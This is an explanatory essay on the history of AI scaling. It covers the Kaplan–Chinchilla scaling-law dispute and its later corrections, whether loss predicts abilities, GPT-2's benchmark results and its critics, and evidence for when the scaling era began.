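The exponent starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and his colleagues measured 0.88 directly, then adjusted that figure for their choice of batch size (the amount of text in each training step).

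The last layer of a language model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's method left out this layer's compute, which is a small share of the total for large models but up to about 90 percent for the smallest ones. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, at least as long as the best total training length for many small models. These models had to train for too long to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because it left small models with only a few hundred steps.

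Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, assumed that Chinchilla's formula was correct and calculated what Kaplan would have found. Kaplan's parameter counts left out embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers. Pearce and Song estimated that embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, but a negligible share of a very large model. When they simulated models of Kaplan's sizes without counting embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.74 without counting embeddings and 0.49 when they counted them.

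Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the parameters missing from Kaplan's count and the small scale of Kaplan's models, while Porian and colleagues also had to change the warm-up and the training settings to explain it. They may disagree partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues mainly the original 0.88. Both papers support Chinchilla's exponents and find that the learning-rate schedule mattered little.

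Pearce and Song also explain why the studies report such different returns to compute. Kaplan found that loss fell as C^(−0.057) in a fit to his raw data, while Chinchilla's formula implies that the part of the loss above a floor, the minimum that no amount of compute can remove, falls as C^(−0.178). Over a limited range of compute, a shallow curve without a floor can look much like a steeper curve with a floor. The two curves diverge only at larger scales, where developers most need the forecast.

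The claim about loss held up fairly well in this dispute, because loss fell smoothly in both studies. The advice based on it was much less reliable. Errors that mattered mainly in models with millions of parameters led developers to make models with hundreds of billions of parameters several times too large. Correcting the advice lowered the loss for the same compute, so the correction was itself an improvement in method.

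### Checking the formula

Chinchilla's own formula had a problem too. Two of Hoffmann's methods supported the 20 tokens per parameter used for Chinchilla, but the published formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to find out why. They did not have the original data, so they measured the positions and colours of the points in a published chart to recover the size, compute and loss of 240 models. Their corrected fit was

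L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods. They found two mistakes in the original analysis. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the formula had also stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original error margins were suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

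The corrected formula shows where the losses of the two large models come from, in nats:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Cost of limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.03 nats, but its shorter training raised it by almost 0.06. Gopher's total loss can't be compared with GPT-3's 1.73, because the texts and tokenizers are different.

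The formula also predicts the bend in the Gopher family. For models trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 2.43 at 417 million parameters and 2.13 at 7.1 billion. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes would reach 1.79 at 280 billion parameters, which is lower than the formula allows for a model of any size trained on that much data. The formula itself gives 2.00. *Scaling Language Models* was therefore probably right that Gopher needed more data and that a plain power law could not continue.

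The corrected formula is still only an empirical fit. The constant 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293, and Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with very little training data, whose losses the formula predicts badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and saw signs that the best models at high compute might be even smaller than they estimated. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. On one set of runs, the combined formula had an error of 0.47 when predicting larger models, compared with 1.48 for Chinchilla's. For the most distant predictions in that test, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

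Following the formula takes a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. These fits all describe pretraining, so reinforcement learning needs separate scaling curves.

### From loss to abilities

By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's, but the difference on benchmarks was much larger. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4. This supports the capability claim, though Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material.

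Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and lower on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. In college mathematics, it scored 32 percent and Gopher scored 37. Some of the lower scores may be noise. Still, a developer who knew only the two models' losses could not have predicted which subjects would improve.

Average loss also does not measure how well a model uses examples placed in its input. Brown and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from such examples. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent without examples and 71.2 percent with several.

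Some abilities also seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If such abilities are common, the capability claim is much less useful, because a smooth loss curve doesn't show what a model will soon be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

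| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady rise in per-token accuracy from 50 to 80 percent would barely change the results, while a rise from 80 to 99 percent would look like a sudden breakthrough. A score that gives credit for each correct token would show the improvement all along.

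This explains many jumps well and fits the smooth loss curves, but the jumps still matter. Someone who asks a model to add two numbers needs the right total, and an answer with nine correct digits out of ten is no use to them. The model does become useful over a short range of scale. Schaeffer argues that researchers might predict this change if they used a finer measure, which leaves open how well they can forecast the scores that people care about.

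One way to predict benchmark scores is to fit an S-shaped curve, since a score can't rise above 100 percent and usually starts near the level of guessing. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes earlier work that found such a curve for MMLU and a set of BIG-bench tasks and concluded that performance on them is predictable. Prediction is harder when every model so far scores near the level of guessing, because many S-curves fit a flat line and they rise at very different scales.

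The broadest check of whether pretraining loss predicts task scores is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a reanalysis of existing data. Some researchers had reported that suitably transformed scores follow a straight line. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. This is a serious problem for predicting particular abilities, but it doesn't show that abilities fail to grow with scale, because a score can rise without following a straight line.

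Part of the trouble is that average loss discards too much information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that averages over many tasks improve smoothly, while single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. Its method trains a neural network to predict task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, this did 44 percent better on average than S-shaped curves based on average loss. The result suggests that token-level losses contain useful information about abilities, although a neural network's forecast is harder to explain than a simple formula.

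*Capability Salience Vector* points out that two models with equal compute can perform differently because they learned from different text. A curve that relates scores to compute may therefore fail when a developer changes the training data, even if it fitted all the earlier models.

Task scores also depend on the text in the prompt. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts them from training compute and prompt length. It assumes that adding relevant text raises scores until the benefit runs out or the prompt exceeds the model's length limit. The fit held over three orders of magnitude in compute and four in prompt length, for Meta's Llama 2 models adapted to read longer texts.

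## GPT-2 as a test of scale

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, the year before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. In its 2018 post on GPT-1, OpenAI had noted that it trained that model on a few thousand books, using one machine with eight graphics processors, and that it saw "significant room for improvement" from using more compute and data. OpenAI tried to achieve that improvement with GPT-2, whose release is one of several dates that people give for the start of the scaling era.

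### Learning tasks from web pages

When GPT-2 appeared, most language systems learned one task at a time from labelled examples, such as thousands of questions with their answers. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* whether a model could learn such tasks just by predicting text. Ordinary writing contains many unintended demonstrations of them. For example, one item in their training data quotes a Canadian politician in French and then translates the words into English. A model that can translate will predict the English better, so next-token prediction favours learning to translate.

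"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" also gives a more formal argument that models can learn tasks through language modelling. Suppose a string contains a translation instruction, an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training counts only the errors in the French part, while language modelling counts the errors in the whole string. The best possible predictor of the whole string is also the best possible predictor of the French part, so both kinds of training have the same ideal solution, though training may not get close to it. In preliminary experiments on strings like these, large enough language models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

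The plan needed text on as many subjects and in as many styles as possible. Common Crawl had plenty, but much of it was unintelligible, so the researchers relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to pick out worthwhile pages. They collected every outside link that other users had given a score of at least 3, 45 million in all. After they removed duplicates and cleaned up the text, the collection, which they called WebText, had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40GB. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and they filtered out pages in languages other than English.

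They trained four transformers on it, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. They didn't train any of the four on the benchmark tasks. Instead, they gave a model text to continue in a way that would complete the task. For a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article. For translation and general-knowledge questions, they put a few solved examples in the prompt. They still called this zero-shot because the model's parameters didn't change.

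### Records and weak scores

GPT-2 beat the earlier records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. Several of these tests use perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 8.6 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Test | Earlier record | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
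| LAMBADA, accuracy | 59.23% | 45.99% | 55.48% | 60.12% | 63.24% |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 85.7% | 87.65% | 92.35% | 93.45% | 93.30% |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

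GPT-2 also scored 70.70 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The previous record was 63.7 percent. The test has only 273 questions, so the improvement amounts to 19 more correct answers. People still did much better. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists human scores above 92 percent on Winograd and above 95 percent on LAMBADA.

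Two of these records depended on adjustments to the test. GPT-2's raw accuracy on LAMBADA was 52.66 percent, below the old record. Many of its wrong answers could have continued the sentence but not ended it, so Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words, which raised the score to 63.24 percent. The previous record also relied on a restriction, since that model chose only among words that appeared in the passage. For datasets such as WikiText-103, the researchers reversed formatting oddities such as punctuation split off from words, which lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-2 beat the WikiText-103 record by only 0.82, so it would probably have fallen short of the record on the text as distributed. Still, that dataset consists of Wikipedia articles, which the researchers had removed from GPT-2's training data.

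Memorised test answers explain little of GPT-2's performance. The researchers found that, on average, 3.2 percent of the eight-word runs in several test sets also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9 percent that appeared in the tests' own training sets. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any WebText overlap reduced GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

GPT-2 did much worse on tasks with more obvious practical uses. Translating French into English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. In the other direction, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they found only 10MB of French in WebText, about 500 times less than researchers normally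 used.

GPT-2's summaries looked right but got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. On an average of three measures of overlap with human summaries, GPT-2 scored 21.40, barely above the 20.98 for three random sentences from the article and well below the 31.55 for the first three sentences. The prompt "TL;DR:" clearly helped, since GPT-2's score fell to 15.03 without it.

GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50 percent for systems that could look things up in documents. The questions weren't easy. Alec Radford tried 100 of them and got 14 right, or 17 counting three he felt he should have known. GPT-2 did best at answering questions about a passage it was given, scoring 55 compared with 89 for people. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, though GPT-2 often used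 shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. Radford and colleagues judged its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able".

OpenAI also found that even GPT-2 underfitted WebText, meaning that it hadn't yet learned all it could from its training data. A model that had mainly memorised the data would do much better on the pages it had trained on than on new ones. GPT-2 did about equally well on both, and both results improved with model size. Longer training was also still lowering the loss. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect a somewhat larger model, or a longer training run, to do better on the same text.

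### What size changed

All four models were trained on WebText, so differences in text quality can't explain the differences between them. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each model and did not report how long they trained each one. Larger models also use more computation per token. But this is a much cleaner test of scale than most comparisons between published models.

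The largest model had about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Converted from perplexity to nats per word, loss on WikiText-103 fell from 3.62 to 2.86, or by 21 percent. Kaplan's law for model size, which OpenAI fitted later, predicts

13.2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.82

That is a fall of 18 percent, which is reasonably close for a different set of texts. Radford and colleagues compared their results with those of Hestness and colleagues and thought that similar trends continued past a billion parameters, though with much more noise from task to task.

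Size made the clearest difference to general knowledge. The smallest model did no better than the 1 percent scored by a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question. GPT-2 answered about five times as many questions correctly as the smallest model. Both had trained on the same WebText pages, so missing facts in the data don't explain the gap.

However, many of the records needed far fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 set nine records on the language-modelling tests, counting accuracy and perplexity separately. The 117-million-parameter model beat four of the old records, including those for perplexity on LAMBADA and WikiText-2. The next size up beat one more, and the third beat another three. Only the WikiText-103 record required the full-size model. Since the smallest model was the same size as GPT-1, something other than size must explain its four records.

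### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

GPT-2's training text differed from GPT-1's in variety as well as size. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* reports that GPT-1 learned from about 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. GPT-2's dataset, WebText, covered far more subjects and kinds of writing. OpenAI's announcement called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data, though the company's own round figures of 5GB and 40GB imply an eightfold increase in data. The change in variety may have mattered more than this increase.

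OpenAI also moved and added some of the steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and changed how it set the parameters' starting values. GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens at once, compared with 512 for GPT-1, and had a larger vocabulary. Each training step used 512 stretches of text instead of 64. None of these changes was a new kind of architecture, but they mean that GPT-2 differed from GPT-1 in more than scale.

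It is unclear how much training compute grew from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI put GPT-1's training at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, much of which was used on repeated data, because the model passed through its books 100 times. A rough estimate for GPT-2 is 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about three times as much, but it could be several times too low.

Size and text make four possible combinations, and OpenAI reported three of them:

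| | GPT-1's books | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | GPT-1 | Smallest of the four models |
| 1,542 million parameters | Not reported | GPT-2 |

Comparing the two models on the right shows the effect of size. Comparing the two in the top row would show most of the effect of the training text, but OpenAI published no GPT-1 scores on the six tests listed earlier. The missing large model, trained only on books, would have shown how much size helps when the training text is narrow.

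Dario Amodei, one of GPT-2's authors, told Patel in 2026 that the model could generalise because it was trained on a broad range of web text. He saw the change from GPT-1 first-hand, but he was recalling it about eight years later, and GPT-1 had also shown some ability to generalise. OpenAI reported in 2018 that GPT-1 could classify film reviews as positive or negative without training on the task. The researchers added the word "very" after a review and checked whether the model gave the higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. It was right about 80 percent of the time. GPT-1's scores on several other tasks rose steadily during training, although they were often low.

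The smallest WebText model's results support Amodei's account, at least for text prediction. Its design differed only slightly from GPT-1's, and it beat specialised models on their own tests. GPT-2 also improved greatly on earlier records for small datasets such as WikiText-2, whose official training sets contain only 1 or 2 million tokens. It did much worse than the earlier record on the One Billion Word test, which has the most training data of its own, partly because the test shuffles its sentences and so removes context GPT-2 could have used. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if much of GPT-2's advantage came from having more and better text.

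Broad training data was not enough for the harder tasks. The small model was trained on all of WebText and still failed at general knowledge. Radford and colleagues write that both question answering and translation needed a large enough model to beat trivial baselines. A large model trained on 5GB of novels would probably have done badly too, since it would have seen few demonstrations of these tasks. Most likely, broad text supplied examples of the tasks and size allowed the model to learn more of them. If so, it makes little sense to split the credit into percentages. GPT-2 is good evidence that scale worked in the broad sense, which includes the search for better data, but it is weaker evidence for pure scale.

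### Fluent text and its critics

Most people judged GPT-2 by its writing rather than its benchmark scores. OpenAI chose the published samples by hand and said that getting a good one usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

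A few days after the announcement, Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) described GPT-2 as OpenAI's latest breakthrough and reprinted a homework essay by the model on the causes of the American Civil War. The essay has the right tone and mostly correct grammar, but it does not answer the question directly and calls the conflict "a war of slavery on behalf of capitalism". The blog post *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* went sentence by sentence through the GPT-2 story about unicorns that OpenAI had showcased. The animals have one horn and then four, and the story suggests that they came from interbreeding between humans and unicorns. As the title implies, readers who skim can easily miss these errors.

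OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It released the 117-million-parameter version in February and the 345-million-parameter version in May, and shared the two larger versions with selected partners. Researchers disagreed about the decision. Some asked OpenAI to publish everything, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended its caution.

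The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the most detailed case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). He praised its fluency and its ability to stay on a topic, and was impressed that engineers had not had to write rules about boats, animals or eclipses. But when his prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one cookie each. It wrote that someone who grew up in Rome spoke fluent Italian, but that someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. GPT-2 was about 20.6 percent accurate on a small benchmark he presented in December 2019.

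Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a system with almost no built-in knowledge could learn to understand the world from data. He concluded that "so far it has failed" and that it was time to invest in other approaches. Ilya Sutskever, another of GPT-2's authors, had told *The New Yorker* that perfect prediction of the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus replied that people routinely understand sentences without having predicted the next word, and that comprehension means working out what has happened, such as how many trophies are now on the table.

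Marcus's examples are good evidence about what GPT-2 could do in 2019. They are much weaker evidence about scaling, because he didn't measure whether larger models made fewer of these mistakes. OpenAI had measured the effect of size, but on other tests. Someone could accept all of his examples and still expect a larger model to answer correctly. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio didn't share Marcus's view of the technology. In a debate with him that December, Bengio said that transformers "work incredibly well".

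### The next hundredfold

In its announcement, OpenAI hypothesized that performance on tasks such as translation would "increase further with more compute and data", because these tasks are part of predicting text in general. This argument gives a reason to expect improvement but does not establish how fast it would happen.

The four models gave only limited help with the rate. Together they covered fewer than four doublings in size, while a hundredfold increase requires almost seven more. Radford and colleagues described the gains as log-linear, meaning that each doubling adds about the same amount. The individual tests are less tidy:

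| Increase in parameters | LAMBADA accuracy gained per doubling | WikiText-103 loss removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 117M to 345M | 6.1 points | 0.23 nats |
| 345M to 762M | 4.1 points | 0.16 nats |
| 762M to 1,542M | 3.1 points | 0.23 nats |

On WikiText-103, the last doubling of model size helped as much as the first, but on LAMBADA the gains halved. If every further doubling had added 3.1 points, as the last one did, a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would have scored about 84 percent on LAMBADA. If the gains had kept shrinking by about a quarter with each doubling, it would have scored about 71 percent. A reader of the GPT-2 paper in 2019 could have defended either forecast. GPT-3's zero-shot score was 76 percent, although differences in scoring make the comparison rough.

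The experiment also did not show where the text for a much larger model would come from. Under Kaplan's later rule, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data, so a model a hundred times larger would need roughly 35 times as much, or 1.4TB if WebText is the starting point. OpenAI had already taken every Reddit link up to the end of 2017 that met its standard. To get more text, it would have to lower the standard or find another way to pick out good pages, and nobody yet knew whether broader but messier text would work as well.

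*The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that raw scores on benchmarks such as LAMBADA also gave no reason to expect the variety of things GPT-3 could do. Branwen suspects that GPT-2 was too small, or trained on too little data, to acquire GPT-3's general ability to learn from examples in a prompt. He had earlier expected the gains to flatten, based on the results of other large language models released between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

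Amodei was also unsure. He later told Patel in an interview that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he put the chance that it would continue at about 50 percent, much higher than others did.

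## When the scaling era began: 2019 and the rival dates

Amodei's recollection of even odds is one reason to date the scaling era from 2019. Dwarkesh Patel chose the same year for his book with Gavin Leech, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*. Ilya Sutskever puts the start slightly later. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", adding that the years were approximate. There are also arguments for 2012, 2015, 2017 and 2022.

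A scaling era requires more than a few large models. Developers must have made growth in scale their main strategy, and a strategy leaves several kinds of evidence:

- Compute: did the growth of training compute change around that date?
- Result: did anyone show that more scale made a system work better?
- Belief: did developers say at the time that they expected more scale to keep working?
- Money: did anyone commit large sums to it?

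Belief and money matter most here, because compute can also grow when chips get cheaper, and a good result may persuade nobody.

| Candidate | Compute | Result | Belief | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: AlexNet | Growth speeds up, perhaps from 2010 | A large network beats older methods | No clear scaling strategy | Two graphics cards for under a week |
| 2015–16: AlphaGo | A jump, on some estimates | A famous win with several causes | Little evidence | Larger corporate budgets |
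| 2017–18: transformer, Baidu's curves, Amodei's memo | Growth at the top slows | Error falls predictably in four fields | Yes, inside OpenAI | Hardware worth millions of dollars |
| 2019: GPT-2 | No record in February, several from September | Four model sizes trained on the same text | Yes at OpenAI, rarely elsewhere | Microsoft puts $1 billion into OpenAI |
| 2020: scaling laws, GPT-3 | Language models catch up with the largest systems | The strongest evidence up to then | Yes at OpenAI, slowly elsewhere | A run with about 160 times GPT-2's compute |
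| 2022: ChatGPT | No break | Huge popularity, but no new test of size | Spreads through the industry | A spending race begins |

### Breaks in the compute trend

The case for 2012 rests partly on OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported nine months before GPT-2 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The series began with AlexNet, a neural network that far outperformed older methods in an image-recognition contest that year, and ended in late 2017 with DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold over that period. If it had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

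OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. This is good evidence that the pace changed, but the exact year is less certain. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis, and concludes that 2010 probably fits better. By then researchers had built networks about as deep as AlexNet, and some had been training on graphics processors for years. In a newer list from the research institute Epoch AI, another vision model from July 2012 used about a quarter more compute than AlexNet.

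AlexNet is also weak evidence of a scaling strategy, since its developers trained it on two graphics cards in five or six days. According to OpenAI, most of the leading results up to 2014 used no more than eight processors, and large runs over the next two years used 10 to 100. Much of the early growth therefore came from equipment a university laboratory could afford. Patel similarly said on Bankless that people noticed in 2012 that neural networks worked, and afterwards asked how to put as much compute as possible into them.

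The 2015 date comes from Sevilla and colleagues, who found that companies had begun to train some models with 10 to 100 times more compute than usual. The first was the original AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in late 2015.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 of all sizes | 21.3 months |
| 2010–2022 | 72 of ordinary scale | 5.7 months |
| September 2015–2022 | 16 of large scale | 9.9 months |

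The large models started with far more compute than the others, but their compute then grew more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues presume that corporate budgets made the jump possible, so spending as well as compute gives this date some support. However, they first picked out the large-scale systems by eye and set a statistical threshold afterwards, and they write that they are not confident in the distinction. The trend also depends strongly on two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them included, the compute of record-setting models doubled about once a year after 2015. Without them, it grew about as fast as before.

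Newer estimates make the 2015 jump look smaller. Epoch AI now estimates the original AlphaGo at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about a quarter more than a language model from December 2014. The increase is clearer in 2016, when an improved AlphaGo reached 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in January and Google's translation system GNMT reached 6.6 × 10²¹ in September. AlphaGo's success also owed a lot to search and records of human games, so it was hard to read as evidence for scale alone.

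### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-2

AlphaGo Zero is an awkward case for anyone who starts the era with GPT-2, because it came 16 months earlier and seems to have used far more compute. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's compute by counting its operations, which gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and from its processors and training time, which gave 0.0058. Multiplying the lower figure by 300,000 gives an estimate for AlphaGo Zero:

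0.0054 × 300,000 × (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI puts GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about eight times the rough estimate that assumes a single pass over its text. The ratio is then

(1.4 × 10²³) / (1.9 × 10²¹) ≈ 74

or about 79 with the higher figure for AlexNet. Since OpenAI aimed to be correct only within a factor of two or three, "roughly 75 times" is as much precision as the numbers allow.

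Epoch AI agreed in an older survey, which put both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. But its newer list gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By that estimate, GPT-2 used about three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

The revision is probably so large because the definition of training changed. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing against itself, and its network had to evaluate many possible positions before each move. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI noted that most of the compute for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master was used to simulate games, and it left both systems out of its main trend. If the newer figure covers only the compute used to adjust the network's parameters, both estimates could be about right.

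The larger figure seems more relevant for dating a strategy, because DeepMind needed the chips both to simulate games and to adjust parameters. AlphaGo Zero shows that a company was willing to use enormous amounts of compute before GPT-2. It is weaker evidence that an era had begun, because no other model in the older Epoch AI survey reached a similar scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020.

GPT-2 wasn't a record even if AlphaGo Zero is left out. On the newer figures, it used about the same compute as the AlphaGo of January 2016 and less than a third as much as GNMT. Records did start to rise quickly later in 2019:

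| Date | Largest training run so far | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | GNMT (translation) | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d (images) | 8.7 × 10²¹ |
| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT (language) | 2.2 × 10²² |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar (games) | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (language) | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The record rose by only about a third in the three years before September 2019, then by a factor of 36 between the image model and GPT-3. That would put the break in 2019, though seven months after GPT-2. The result is fragile because one revised estimate could change the whole sequence, as AlphaGo Zero shows. Sevilla and colleagues also warn against fitting trends to record-setting models, because outliers tend to dominate them.

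The result is different for a broader set of models. Among models that ranked in the ten largest at their release, Epoch AI found that growth in training compute slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018, though the slowdown could have come anywhere from late 2016 to August 2019. Developers may have spent the earlier years using up spare computing capacity, then needed large dedicated clusters to go beyond about 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI isn't confident in that explanation, but if it's right, the later growth, though slower, is better evidence of a deliberate strategy than the earlier growth.

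The training compute of language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, much faster than that of AI systems in general. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. Google used 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train BERT in October 2018 and 3.3 × 10²² to train T5 a year later, almost 120 times as much. Language models therefore grew very fast in 2019, but the growth had begun before GPT-2.

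### What developers believed before GPT-2

Judged by compute, the transformer is a poor starting point for the scaling era. Epoch AI estimates that the original took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, while GNMT had used about 900 times as much nine months earlier. The transformer mattered to scaling because it made later growth practical, but its inventors presented it as a better way to translate that needed less compute to train. Baidu's error curves from the same year are better evidence, since they showed performance improving predictably with data in four fields. The best evidence that researchers believed in scaling comes from OpenAI, but it is hard to date.

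Amodei dates his "Big Blob of Compute" memo to 2017, but he also told Patel that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He recalled that Sutton's essay followed "a couple years later", which fits a 2017 memo but not one written just after GPT-1, since Sutton published only nine months after that release. On Bankless, Patel gave the year as 2018, adding "I believe". His dates are also unreliable, since in the same conversation he put the transformer and the scaling-law papers a year too late.

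Both of Amodei's memories could be partly right. He describes Alec Radford as already working on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may have seen early results and later remembered them as the release. People often remember what had just happened more easily than the year, which slightly favours mid-2018. Only a dated copy of the memo could settle the question.

In the May 2018 OpenAI analysis, Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote that within many fields "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance". They estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. They thought the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive. But they also wrote that massive compute sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. Whatever the date of the memo, belief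 in scale at OpenAI was at least nine months older than GPT-2.

Their trend stopped holding almost immediately. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used nearly 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that puts GPT-3's compute at only 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's. They think both the OpenAI analysis and Lyzhov's went wrong by fitting one trend to a small sample that mixed ordinary and very large models. Either way, growth slowed just after the clearest statements of the belief.

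### The case for 2019, and for 2020

The most direct testimony for 2019 is Amodei's recollection that he first saw the scaling that year and gave it even odds. It isn't entirely clear what the odds were for. Patel had asked him how close AI is to human-level ability, and right after mentioning the even odds he gave a 90 percent chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The even odds may therefore have been for something like that, which is a much bigger claim than saying the next model would be better.

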